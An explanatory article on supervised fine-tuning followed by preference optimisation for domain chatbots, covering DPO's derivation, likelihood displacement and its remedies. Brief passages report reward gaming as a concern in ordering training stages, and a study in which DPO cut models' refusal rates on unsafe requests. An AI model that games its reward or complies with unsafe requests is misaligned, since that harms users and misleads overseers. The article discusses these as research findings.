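# Supervised fine-tuning on domain dialogue followed by preference optimisation: what each stage adds to a specialised language model

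## The two training stages and why builders of specialised models use them

Builders can adapt a language model to one line of work, such as answering patients' questions or tutoring pupils, in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example replies. In the second, preference optimisation, they supply two replies to the same message, mark one as better, and train the model to favour it. The training data is mostly domain dialogue, meaning conversations from a single field, either real or synthetic (written by another language model).

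### What the builder starts from

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, its developer runs it over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write a reply, the trained network predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again, as Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers.

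Pre-training yields a base model, which can only continue text. Verma (2026) gives an example in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the training that follows. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since quiz questions in its training text tend to come in lists. The answer is probably in the weights, but nothing in pre-training made the model more likely to answer than to continue the quiz. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions, generally by supervised fine-tuning and often with preference training afterwards.

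Builders of specialised models start from both base models and instruct models. In *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the models in that field and list the starting point of each. Lingdan's developers began with the base version of the Chinese model Baichuan 2, while TCMChat's developers began with a chat version from the same family. The starting point matters when judging what a training stage added, because an instruct model may already include another developer's preference training.

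### One patient message, two kinds of training

A patient might write to a clinic's chatbot: "I've had a headache for three days and paracetamol barely helps. Should I be worried?"

SFT needs one good reply to this message. A doctor might write: "Most headaches pass, but I'd like to check a few things. Did it start suddenly? Do you have a fever, a stiff neck or any change in your vision?" Training then raises the probability of that reply, token by token, given the patient's message. After thousands of such examples, the model's replies start to resemble the doctor's in length and tone, and they tend to put questions before advice. But this stage includes no bad replies, and the training signal can't mark the question about the stiff neck as more important than the choice between "a fever" and "a temperature".

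Preference optimisation uses the same message with two replies, one chosen and one rejected, which form a preference pair. The chosen reply could be: "Did it come on suddenly, or do you have a fever or a stiff neck? If so, please get urgent care today." The rejected one could be: "That sounds like a tension headache. Rest, drink water and try ibuprofen." The rejected reply is fluent and polite, and may be correct, but it diagnoses without asking anything. Training on the pair makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

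Preference optimisation has two main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and the builder uses their judgements to fit a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. The language model then generates new replies, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These replies are called on-policy because they come from the model being trained, rather than from a doctor or another model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on stored pairs of compared replies. It measures how far the model has moved from a frozen copy, the reference model, which is usually the model that came out of SFT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups both methods under the name preference fine-tuning.

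### Where the recipe came from

The sequence took its present shape in work on summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, began with a model that had learned by SFT to summarise Reddit posts. They collected comparisons between summaries, 64,832 in the set they released, then fitted a reward model and applied reinforcement learning. They had three complaints about imitation alone:

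- It treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym as the same sort of error.
- It pushes the model to give some probability to every human example, including the poor ones.
- Quality can fall once the model has to continue its own text instead of a person's.

In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came from length, which accounted for about a third of the gap over SFT in the larger of the paper's two feedback models.

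OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write example replies and rank the model's outputs. The SFT set held about 13,000 prompts, the ranking set 33,000, and the reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors preferred the replies of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. This finding greatly improved the recipe's reputation, but it compares a model trained with both stages to one trained with neither, so it doesn't show which stage produced the preference.

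Reinforcement learning also took about twelve times as much computation as SFT for the largest InstructGPT models. Türkoğlu collects the figures: 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for SFT, 60 for reinforcement learning and 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. The first two stages together took less than 2% as much computation as pre-training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that a builder can pursue the same goal as RLHF with a simple classification loss on stored preference pairs, without fitting a reward model or generating text during training. They tested it on models of up to six billion parameters. DPO still follows a round of supervised training. In the standard version, the SFT model writes both replies for people to compare and then serves as the reference. If a builder has only a public set of pairs and no matching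 SFT model, they advise training on the chosen replies first to make a reference.

Developers of specialised models adopted each variant soon after it appeared. According to the table in Li and colleagues' review, HuatuoGPT (May 2023) used reinforcement learning with AI feedback instead of human judgements, Zhongjing (August 2023) used RLHF, Huang-Di (January 2024) used DPO, and Tianyi (May 2025) used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which is related to DPO. Developers have also used these methods in fields with far less dialogue. *StatLLaMA* (2026) reports the first empirical evaluation of DPO in statistics, alongside a reinforcement learning method.

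### Where the recipe stands in 2026

For general-purpose models, the two stages are now often part of a longer sequence. The openly published Tülu 3 recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows to train its own models, has three phases: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last phase, a fixed program scores each reply by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether the reply obeys a stated constraint.

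Other developers have dropped DPO. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe that starts with SFT on nine million examples and ends with RLHF. The six stages in between use reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, mostly with rewards that a program can check. The team ordered the stages largely by how easily a model could game the reward. They put RLHF last because its reward is a judge's opinion of open-ended writing, where they saw the greatest risk of gaming.

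According to Verma, a builder can often leave out preference tuning when a program can check the answer, but needs it when quality is a matter of tone, style or helpfulness. Most domain dialogue is of the second kind. A program can mark a multiple-choice medical exam, but no program can decide whether the reply to the patient with the headache was good. This is probably the main reason builders still use the older two-stage recipe in medicine, tutoring and counselling while general-purpose developers move on to other rewards.

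### Why builders choose it

Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, a doctor who needs several minutes to write a careful reply can pick the better of two drafts much faster. The InstructGPT data fit this pattern, since rankings covered more than twice as many prompts as written examples did.

DPO also suits small teams. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a review for radiologists, rates DPO as cheaper, simpler and more stable than RLHF. Hospitals and universities can afford the hardware. Li and colleagues report that memory-saving methods let groups fine-tune models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on as few as four data-centre graphics processors. Builders can also try DPO without a vast data set. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* applied SFT and then DPO to two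 instruct models on four clinical tasks, with fewer than 5,000 training examples for each, starting DPO from the best SFT model.

Together AI, a commercial model-training service, advises customers whose data differ much from the model's pre-training text to run SFT first and then continue from that checkpoint with DPO. Each line of the customer's training file holds a conversation, a preferred reply and a non-preferred one. The preferred replies also serve as the SFT examples, so one dataset supplies both stages. The company says that this sequence usually gives a "noticeably better model" than DPO alone on unfamiliar tasks. It offers no figures, and the comparison doesn't show whether adding DPO to a good SFT model is worth the trouble.

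Builders also use both stages partly out of habit. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed applications from 2023 to 2025 in question answering, mathematics, coding and tool use in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, and found a rapid shift towards pipelines that combine the two kinds of training. They describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning as common practice wherever a builder can train a reliable reward model, and say that it typically achieves the highest reported performance. Reported performance is weak evidence here, because builders have more reason to publish results when a second stage helped than when it did nothing.

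### How common each stage is

The two-stage recipe is less standard in practice than descriptions of it suggest, at least in medicine. In *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature up to July 2024 and called SFT and RLHF the two pivotal stages of fine-tuning. They counted 49 studies that applied SFT to medical text and 43 that applied it to text combined with images, but gave no count for RLHF.

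A table in Li and colleagues' review lists 24 major models for traditional Chinese medicine. All 24 had SFT, and four had a preference stage of any kind. Thirteen had further pre-training on medical text, so builders in this field more often added a stage before SFT than after it. None of the eight newest models, from July 2025 onwards, has a preference stage. Some of those eight were built from instruct or reasoning models, and their builders may have considered any preference training those models already had sufficient.

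Many clinical researchers use language models without fine-tuning them. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* found that 30 of 40 studies used models as released. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* sorted 35 studies from 2024 to 2026 by method, with no separate category for preference optimisation. Seven relied on fine-tuning, 17 on retrieval (giving the model relevant documents when it is asked a question), and 11 on a mixture.

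The supply of data explains much of this. SFT examples often exist already. For instance, one set that Li and colleagues describe contains about 70,000 real conversations between doctors and patients. Such records seldom include two replies to the same message with a judgement of which was better, and the reviewers note that preference data with expert labels are scarce and costly in their field. Choosing between replies may be quicker than writing one, but somebody still has to produce the second reply and pay someone to choose.

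### Where preference pairs come from

Builders therefore have to manufacture their pairs, and they have five usual ways of doing it.

- Experts in the field rank several replies to the same message, or an AI judge does so in their place to save money.
- A strong model and a weaker one answer the same message, and the builder marks the strong model's reply as chosen without anyone comparing the two.
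- An examination question supplies both sides, with the correct option as the chosen reply and one of the wrong options as the rejected reply.
- The builder collects replies in which the model itself went wrong and pairs each with a repaired version, an approach close to Together AI's advice to set a specific failure against the desired behaviour.
- A separate model predicts what each reply would do for the user, for instance whether a pupil would get the next step right after reading it, and the reply with the better forecast becomes the chosen one.

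## What the two training losses reward and penalise

Both stages work by gradient descent. The training software computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss therefore defines what counts as an improvement. In DPO, the loss can fall even when the good reply has become less likely.

### The SFT loss

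A training conversation is one long string of tokens, $w_1, \dots, w_T$, in which a patient and a doctor, or a pupil and a tutor, take turns. The builder wants the model to learn only the professional's side. So the model reads the whole conversation, but the loss counts only the tokens in the assistant's turns:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

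Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a token given the preceding tokens. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the patient's messages and any system instructions. An assistant token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Some implementations divide the sum by the number of assistant tokens.

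The loss gives every counted token the same weight, and its gradient takes no account of whether an alternative token would also have been acceptable. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that one training step raises the score of the example's token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If the doctor wrote "fever", and the model gave "temperature" a probability of 0.3 and "tattoo" 0.001, the step pushes "temperature" down 300 times as hard as "tattoo". In a competent model the most likely alternatives are mostly acceptable, so SFT tends to push down acceptable wordings the most.

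*LP-SFT* (2026) describes a variant of supervised fine-tuning with an extra loss term that protects plausible alternatives. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the complete method averaged 58.8 across tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, while versions missing a component averaged 56.8 to 57.5. The variant still has no way to mark a reply as wrong.

Ren and Sutherland ran supervised fine-tuning on chosen replies only and tracked how likely the model was to give other replies. Rejected replies to the same questions also became more likely at first, because they resemble the chosen ones, and became less likely only later. Throughout training, the model also became more likely to answer a question with a good reply to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one source of hallucination, since a model could answer one question with phrases it learned from another.

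### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of RLHF. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The aim is a model $\pi$ whose replies score highly without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the replies that $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalises this divergence.

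This problem has an exact solution. Collecting terms turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$, which makes the divergence zero. This ideal model multiplies each reply's probability under the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one reply scores 0.2 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4.

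Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible reply. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ideal model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons from 1952, assumes that people prefer the chosen reply $y_w$ to the rejected reply $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 88% when the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 2.

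Only the difference between two rewards matters here, and both replies answer the same prompt. Substituting the rearranged reward therefore cancels $\beta \log Z(x)$. What remains is a probability that the software can compute from two models and two replies. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and taking the negative logarithm, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big]$$

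Here $\rho(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the log-ratio of a reply, which is positive if the reply is more likely under the trained model than under the reference. Each of the two terms in the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times a log-ratio and acts as an implicit reward for one reply.

The derivation assumes that one score per reply explains the judgements. If two clinicians disagree about whether to reassure or refer a patient, the Bradley-Terry model can only treat the disagreement as noise. The derivation also assumes that somebody compared the replies, which isn't true when the person building the pairs simply marks a stronger model's reply as chosen.

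### The gradient and the role of beta

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term combines an SFT step on the chosen reply with a reversed SFT step on the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair. At the start, the trained model equals the reference, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. The weight approaches 1 for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order relative to the reference, and drops below 0.05 once the margin passes 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

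The weight DPO gives a pair never reaches zero. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO makes a reply more likely when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current model. Most data sets have one judgement per pair, so the recorded winner has a 100% win rate. No finite margin between the two replies implies a 100% chance, so the loss keeps rewarding a wider margin for as long as training runs.

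In the original objective, a larger $\beta$ penalises departure from the reference more heavily. In the loss, $\beta$ sets how much the log-probability gap between the two replies must grow to reach a given margin. For a margin of 2, the gap must grow by 4 if $\beta$ is 0.5, by 20 if it is 0.1 and by 200 if it is 0.01. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move much further from the reference before the weight fades. When Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran DPO directly on a base model in *Balancing the Budget*, lower values gave slightly better results in mathematics, probably because worked solutions lay far from the short answers the base model tended to give.

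### A worked example

This example uses the patient with the headache again, with $\beta = 0.1$. The chosen reply asks about warning signs, and the rejected one diagnoses a tension headache straight away. The table gives the log-probability of each whole reply under the reference model and under two models that training might produce.

| Model | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Margin | Loss | Weight |
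|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (start) | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Outcome A | −36 | −52 | 1.8 | 0.153 | 0.14 |
| Outcome B | −44 | −62 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

In outcome A, the chosen reply gains 4 and the rejected one loses 14, as most people would expect from preference training. The gap grows by 18, which gives a margin of 1.8 and a loss of 0.153.

In outcome B the log-probabilities of both replies have fallen, the chosen one's by 4 and the rejected one's by 24. The gap has grown by 20, so the loss is lower than in outcome A. But the chosen reply is now $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely than before training. Probabilities over all possible replies must add up to one, so the probability these two replies lost has gone to replies outside the pair, and the loss has no term for those.

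The reference in this example also gives the rejected reply the higher probability, which causes a separate problem. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* that the weight on such a pair can fade while the model still ranks the rejected reply higher. In their illustration, with $\beta = 1$, the reference favours the rejected reply by 3 and the trained model still favours it by 1, but the weight has already dropped to 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight would be 0.45, so the effect matters mainly where the reference is wrong by a wide margin.

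Such pairs made up about 45% of UltraFeedback, a widely used general preference set, even when the reference model had already had preference training. After ordinary DPO, the model gave the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one in only 55.9% of held-out pairs. Treating the reference as neutral on such pairs raised the figure to 60.4%. Length probably explains some of the shortfall, since a longer reply has a lower total log-probability whatever its quality.

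### Likelihood displacement

By early 2024, several groups had seen chosen replies lose probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen replies while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good replies, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. For the headache patient, a shift to the same questions in different words would do no harm, and any exact wording of a reply is very improbable anyway.

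Earlier researchers had attributed the falling probability of preferred responses to small models, long replies, large data sets or the SFT stage. To rule out most of these causes, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, in which the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. Across three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probability of the preferred token fell by at least 0.21 in every setting they report. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

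Their explanation is geometric. A language model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each possible next token by how well that token's vector aligns with it. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, presumably including their negative sense, so the remaining direction can align better with "Yes" than with "No".

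For longer replies, they derived a score called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected replies, the score is $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen replies lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability in the sets with low scores. Edit distance, which counts differing characters or words, did not predict the effect.

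The same study shows that displacement can make deployed models refuse unsafe requests less often. The researchers had two instruct models each write two replies to unsafe requests, marked refusals as better, and trained the models with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so training mostly penalised one refusal in favour of another. A builder who samples two drafts from a good SFT model could easily get pairs like these.

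Ren and Sutherland found another cause of the same result, which they call the squeezing effect. A softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities that sum to one, so lowering the probability of a fairly likely token frees some for the others. If the token was already improbable, pushing it down hard frees very little, and the training step instead moves probability from nearly all the other tokens to the most likely one. Replies written by people or by another model are often improbable under the model being trained, so they are the most prone to this effect.

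They tested the idea on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two general data sets. During DPO, the chosen replies, the rejected replies and paraphrases of both all became less likely. But the log-probability of the model's own top choice at each position, summed over a reply, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The top choice isn't necessarily a good one, and the researchers link this effect to models repeating the same phrases. Longer SFT beforehand made the likelihood of both chosen and rejected replies fall further. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the analysis to on-policy reinforcement learning.

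### Later work on the causes

One simple condition covers much of this. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) writes the speed at which each reply's likelihood changes in terms of the two gradients. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies. In DPO both have the same weight, so after a small step on one pair the chosen reply loses probability exactly when

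$$\langle s_w, s_l \rangle > \|s_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the CHES score, with gradients in place of internal vectors. The inequality can hold only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected reply's gradient is larger. This fits Razin and colleagues' observation that pairs with high CHES scores often have a rejected reply longer than the chosen one.

The chosen replies don't always lose probability. They gained it when Razin's group trained on pairs written by a varied set of other models and labelled by people. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a second argument for expecting a fall. Averaged over replies from the reference model, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Any model that moves away from its reference must therefore make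 the reference's typical replies less likely on average. This implies a fall in the *chosen* replies only if they are typical of the reference, which they may well be if the builder also used them as SFT examples, as Together AI recommends.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the fault to the penalty. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the replies in the data set. Under that objective, the optimal model cuts the probability of every reply in the data to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference value, provided some unseen reply has a reward at least as high as theirs. So although DPO is derived from a penalty that keeps the model close to the reference over all possible replies, the loss itself does not enforce this.

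*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the cancelled term $Z(x)$, since without it nothing in the loss constrains the pair's total probability. The paper also helps explain why DPO often improves a model's writing while the chosen replies become less probable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in log-probability, but the largest fall in a reply was typically about 10. A few tokens with such large falls account for much of the drop. In outcome B above, the chosen reply's loss of 4 could come from one token that fell by 10 while the others gained a total of 6.

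Displacement also occurs on test data, as *DPO-Shift* (2025) found by comparing likelihoods before and after DPO. It seems to do more harm when there are few good replies. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few replies are correct. By the same reasoning, displacement should harm a model's answers about drug doses more than its expressions of sympathy, which have many acceptable wordings.

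### Remedies in the data and the loss

The simplest remedy is to choose pairs more carefully. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. The benefit disappeared when they kept more than about 15%. Filtering this strictly would require a builder with a few thousand expert-labelled pairs to discard most of them.

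Ren and Sutherland instead changed the SFT stage, training on both the chosen and the rejected replies before running DPO. The rejected replies are then no longer improbable when DPO starts to lower their probability, which weakens the squeezing. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Developers of medical models may still hesitate to teach a model unsafe replies and rely on DPO to remove them.

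Pipano and colleagues changed the loss, replacing the KL penalty with one that is lowest when a reply keeps the probability the reference model gave it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts with each loss and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with the starting model's. With DPO, the win rate was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With the new loss, it stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so the new loss prevented the decline but hardly improved on the starting model. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen replies that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in all three later passes. Stopping DPO early may therefore achieve much of what the new loss does.

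Im and colleagues added a loss term that keeps the combined, length-adjusted probability of the preferred and rejected replies near its starting value. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gave relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares replies, and more than 9% on general tests.

Some remedies limit how strongly training lowers the rejected reply's probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies image-and-text models, traces squeezing to rejected replies that are too easy, for which DPO's own weight does not shrink the gradient enough. *ACPO* (2026), also on image-and-text models, keeps the chosen reply steady so that most of the change falls on the rejected one. Its baseline shows that researchers now use the term displacement loosely. Under standard DPO, the chosen reply's implicit reward fell from an earlier peak to about +2, while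 the rejected reply's fell to −25. A positive reward means that the chosen reply was still more likely than under the reference, so if training started from that reference, this run doesn't meet Razin's definition.

### Adding an SFT term

The most common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen reply to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

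In the worked example, the new term is 36 for outcome A and 44 for outcome B, while the DPO loss differs by only 0.026. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.003 therefore gives outcome A the lower total loss. If the software averages the term over the tokens of a 25-token chosen reply, the threshold rises to about 0.08. Published values of $\lambda$ are therefore hard to compare without knowing whether the researchers summed or averaged the term. Single-stage methods such as ORPO go further and combine imitation with preference from the start.

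Yuan, Yu and colleagues tried weights for the extra term from 0.01 to 0.5 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found 0.03 best. They report that at 0.5 the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which suggests that they averaged it over tokens. At the best weight, AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate rose only slightly, from 24.3% to 26.1%, and the uncorrected rate stayed at 21.9%. They picked the weight on the same benchmark, so some of the gain could be luck.

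Some other methods rely heavily on the SFT term. When *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) removed it from a method that ranks several replies, accuracy on hard chained sums fell from 39.75% to 6.69%. The remaining loss only compared replies with each other and gave the model no example to imitate. DPO depends on the SFT term much less, probably because it starts from an SFT model and measures change against it.

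*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports results that varied by task. The term made training steadier but could cause overfitting on simple examples. Running SFT on the chosen replies before DPO was the most stable option, with the lowest final loss and the most correctly ordered pairs. Neither measure is strong evidence of better replies, since outcome B also has the lower loss and the correct order.

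A model can lose other abilities even when the chosen replies stay likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) applied the two-stage recipe to questions about company filings. Yuan fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 862 chat examples, then trained it on 549 preference pairs using a length-adjusted DPO loss with an SFT term of weight 0.5, repeating the second stage with eight random seeds. The chosen replies stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely.

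Accuracy barely changed for extracting details from a filing, fell by 3.5 points for writing structured tool calls, and fell by 30 points for sorting questions into five categories. The sorting task requires only a label, while most of the preference pairs rewarded long analytical answers. Yuan did not run a version without the SFT term, so the experiment doesn't show whether the term limited the declines or contributed to them.

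The term also fails to prevent a more extreme breakdown. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied losses that rank replies by their average log-probability per token. Training shifted the model's internal vectors by nearly the same amount for chosen and rejected replies. In the collapsing runs they measured, that shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so it had little effect on the loss. Eventually one token dominated. A Llama-2 model put the best reply first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost every text it generated ended up repeating the fragment "textt".

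Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under this loss, and adding an SFT term did not prevent it. Standard DPO produced a similar shift but no collapse, even with three times the usual training. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen replies best also wrote the replies that two reward models most often scored below the base model's.

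## Theoretical arguments for and against a second stage

A developer with 5,000 preference pairs could run SFT on the 5,000 chosen replies and discard the rejected ones. Anyone arguing for a second stage therefore has to explain what a model can learn from the rejected replies, or from comparing the two, that it can't learn from the chosen replies alone.

### What rejected replies add

Ren and Sutherland found that SFT on chosen replies also makes rejected ones more likely, at least at first. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports the same effect in a 350-million-parameter model fine-tuned on a public set of assistant dialogues from Anthropic, with the rejected replies sometimes ending up more probable than the chosen ones.

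Wrong answers can also teach a model faster than right ones. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) varied the number of wrong answers used to train a model on multiple-choice questions. During one critical phase, each training example improved accuracy far more than in SFT on right answers only. Plausible wrong answers had the most effect, and SFT on right answers did little to make them less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this result by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, which are then used as negative examples.

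Near misses carry a risk, though. Razin and colleagues found that the chosen reply loses the most probability when the two replies have similar internal representations, and "take 500 mg" and "take 5,000 mg" may well be such a pair. Hamdan and Yuret's model picks an answer by a ratio of likelihoods, which can improve even if both answers become less likely. Their result may not fully apply to chatbots, which have to write the answer.

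### Learning from two weak replies

A model can learn how to improve from a comparison of two replies even when neither is good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from UltraFeedback every reply by a model about as strong as a small Llama 3 model or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen replies cut the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, probably because it learned to imitate weaker models. Using DPO instead, on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

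In a simpler experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per reply. After SFT on replies with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference gave 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1. SFT moves a model towards its examples, while DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between two replies, and the pair doesn't specify how far to move. Pairs that reward slightly more sympathy could therefore make a counselling chatbot far too sympathetic.

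Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the idea for logistic regression, where each classifier is a vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true vector $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of those angles for a better and a worse teacher. Training a student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along $v$, the difference between the teachers' unit vectors, and

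$$\langle v, \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

however poor both teachers are. The teachers' errors also push the student in useless directions. In high dimensions these are almost always nearly orthogonal to the student's own errors, so the student improves if training stops in time. The proof covers linear classifiers and a loss without DPO's reference model or sigmoid, so for language models it is an intuition and not a guarantee.

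The method has limits in practice too. The gains levelled off once an LLM judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected replies differed by about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's replies to those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models from the same family made it worse. In those runs the model became less likely to produce either reply, and the researchers suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour. A hospital that pairs an excellent expert reply with a good one could run into the same problem.

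### Spreading and concentrating probability

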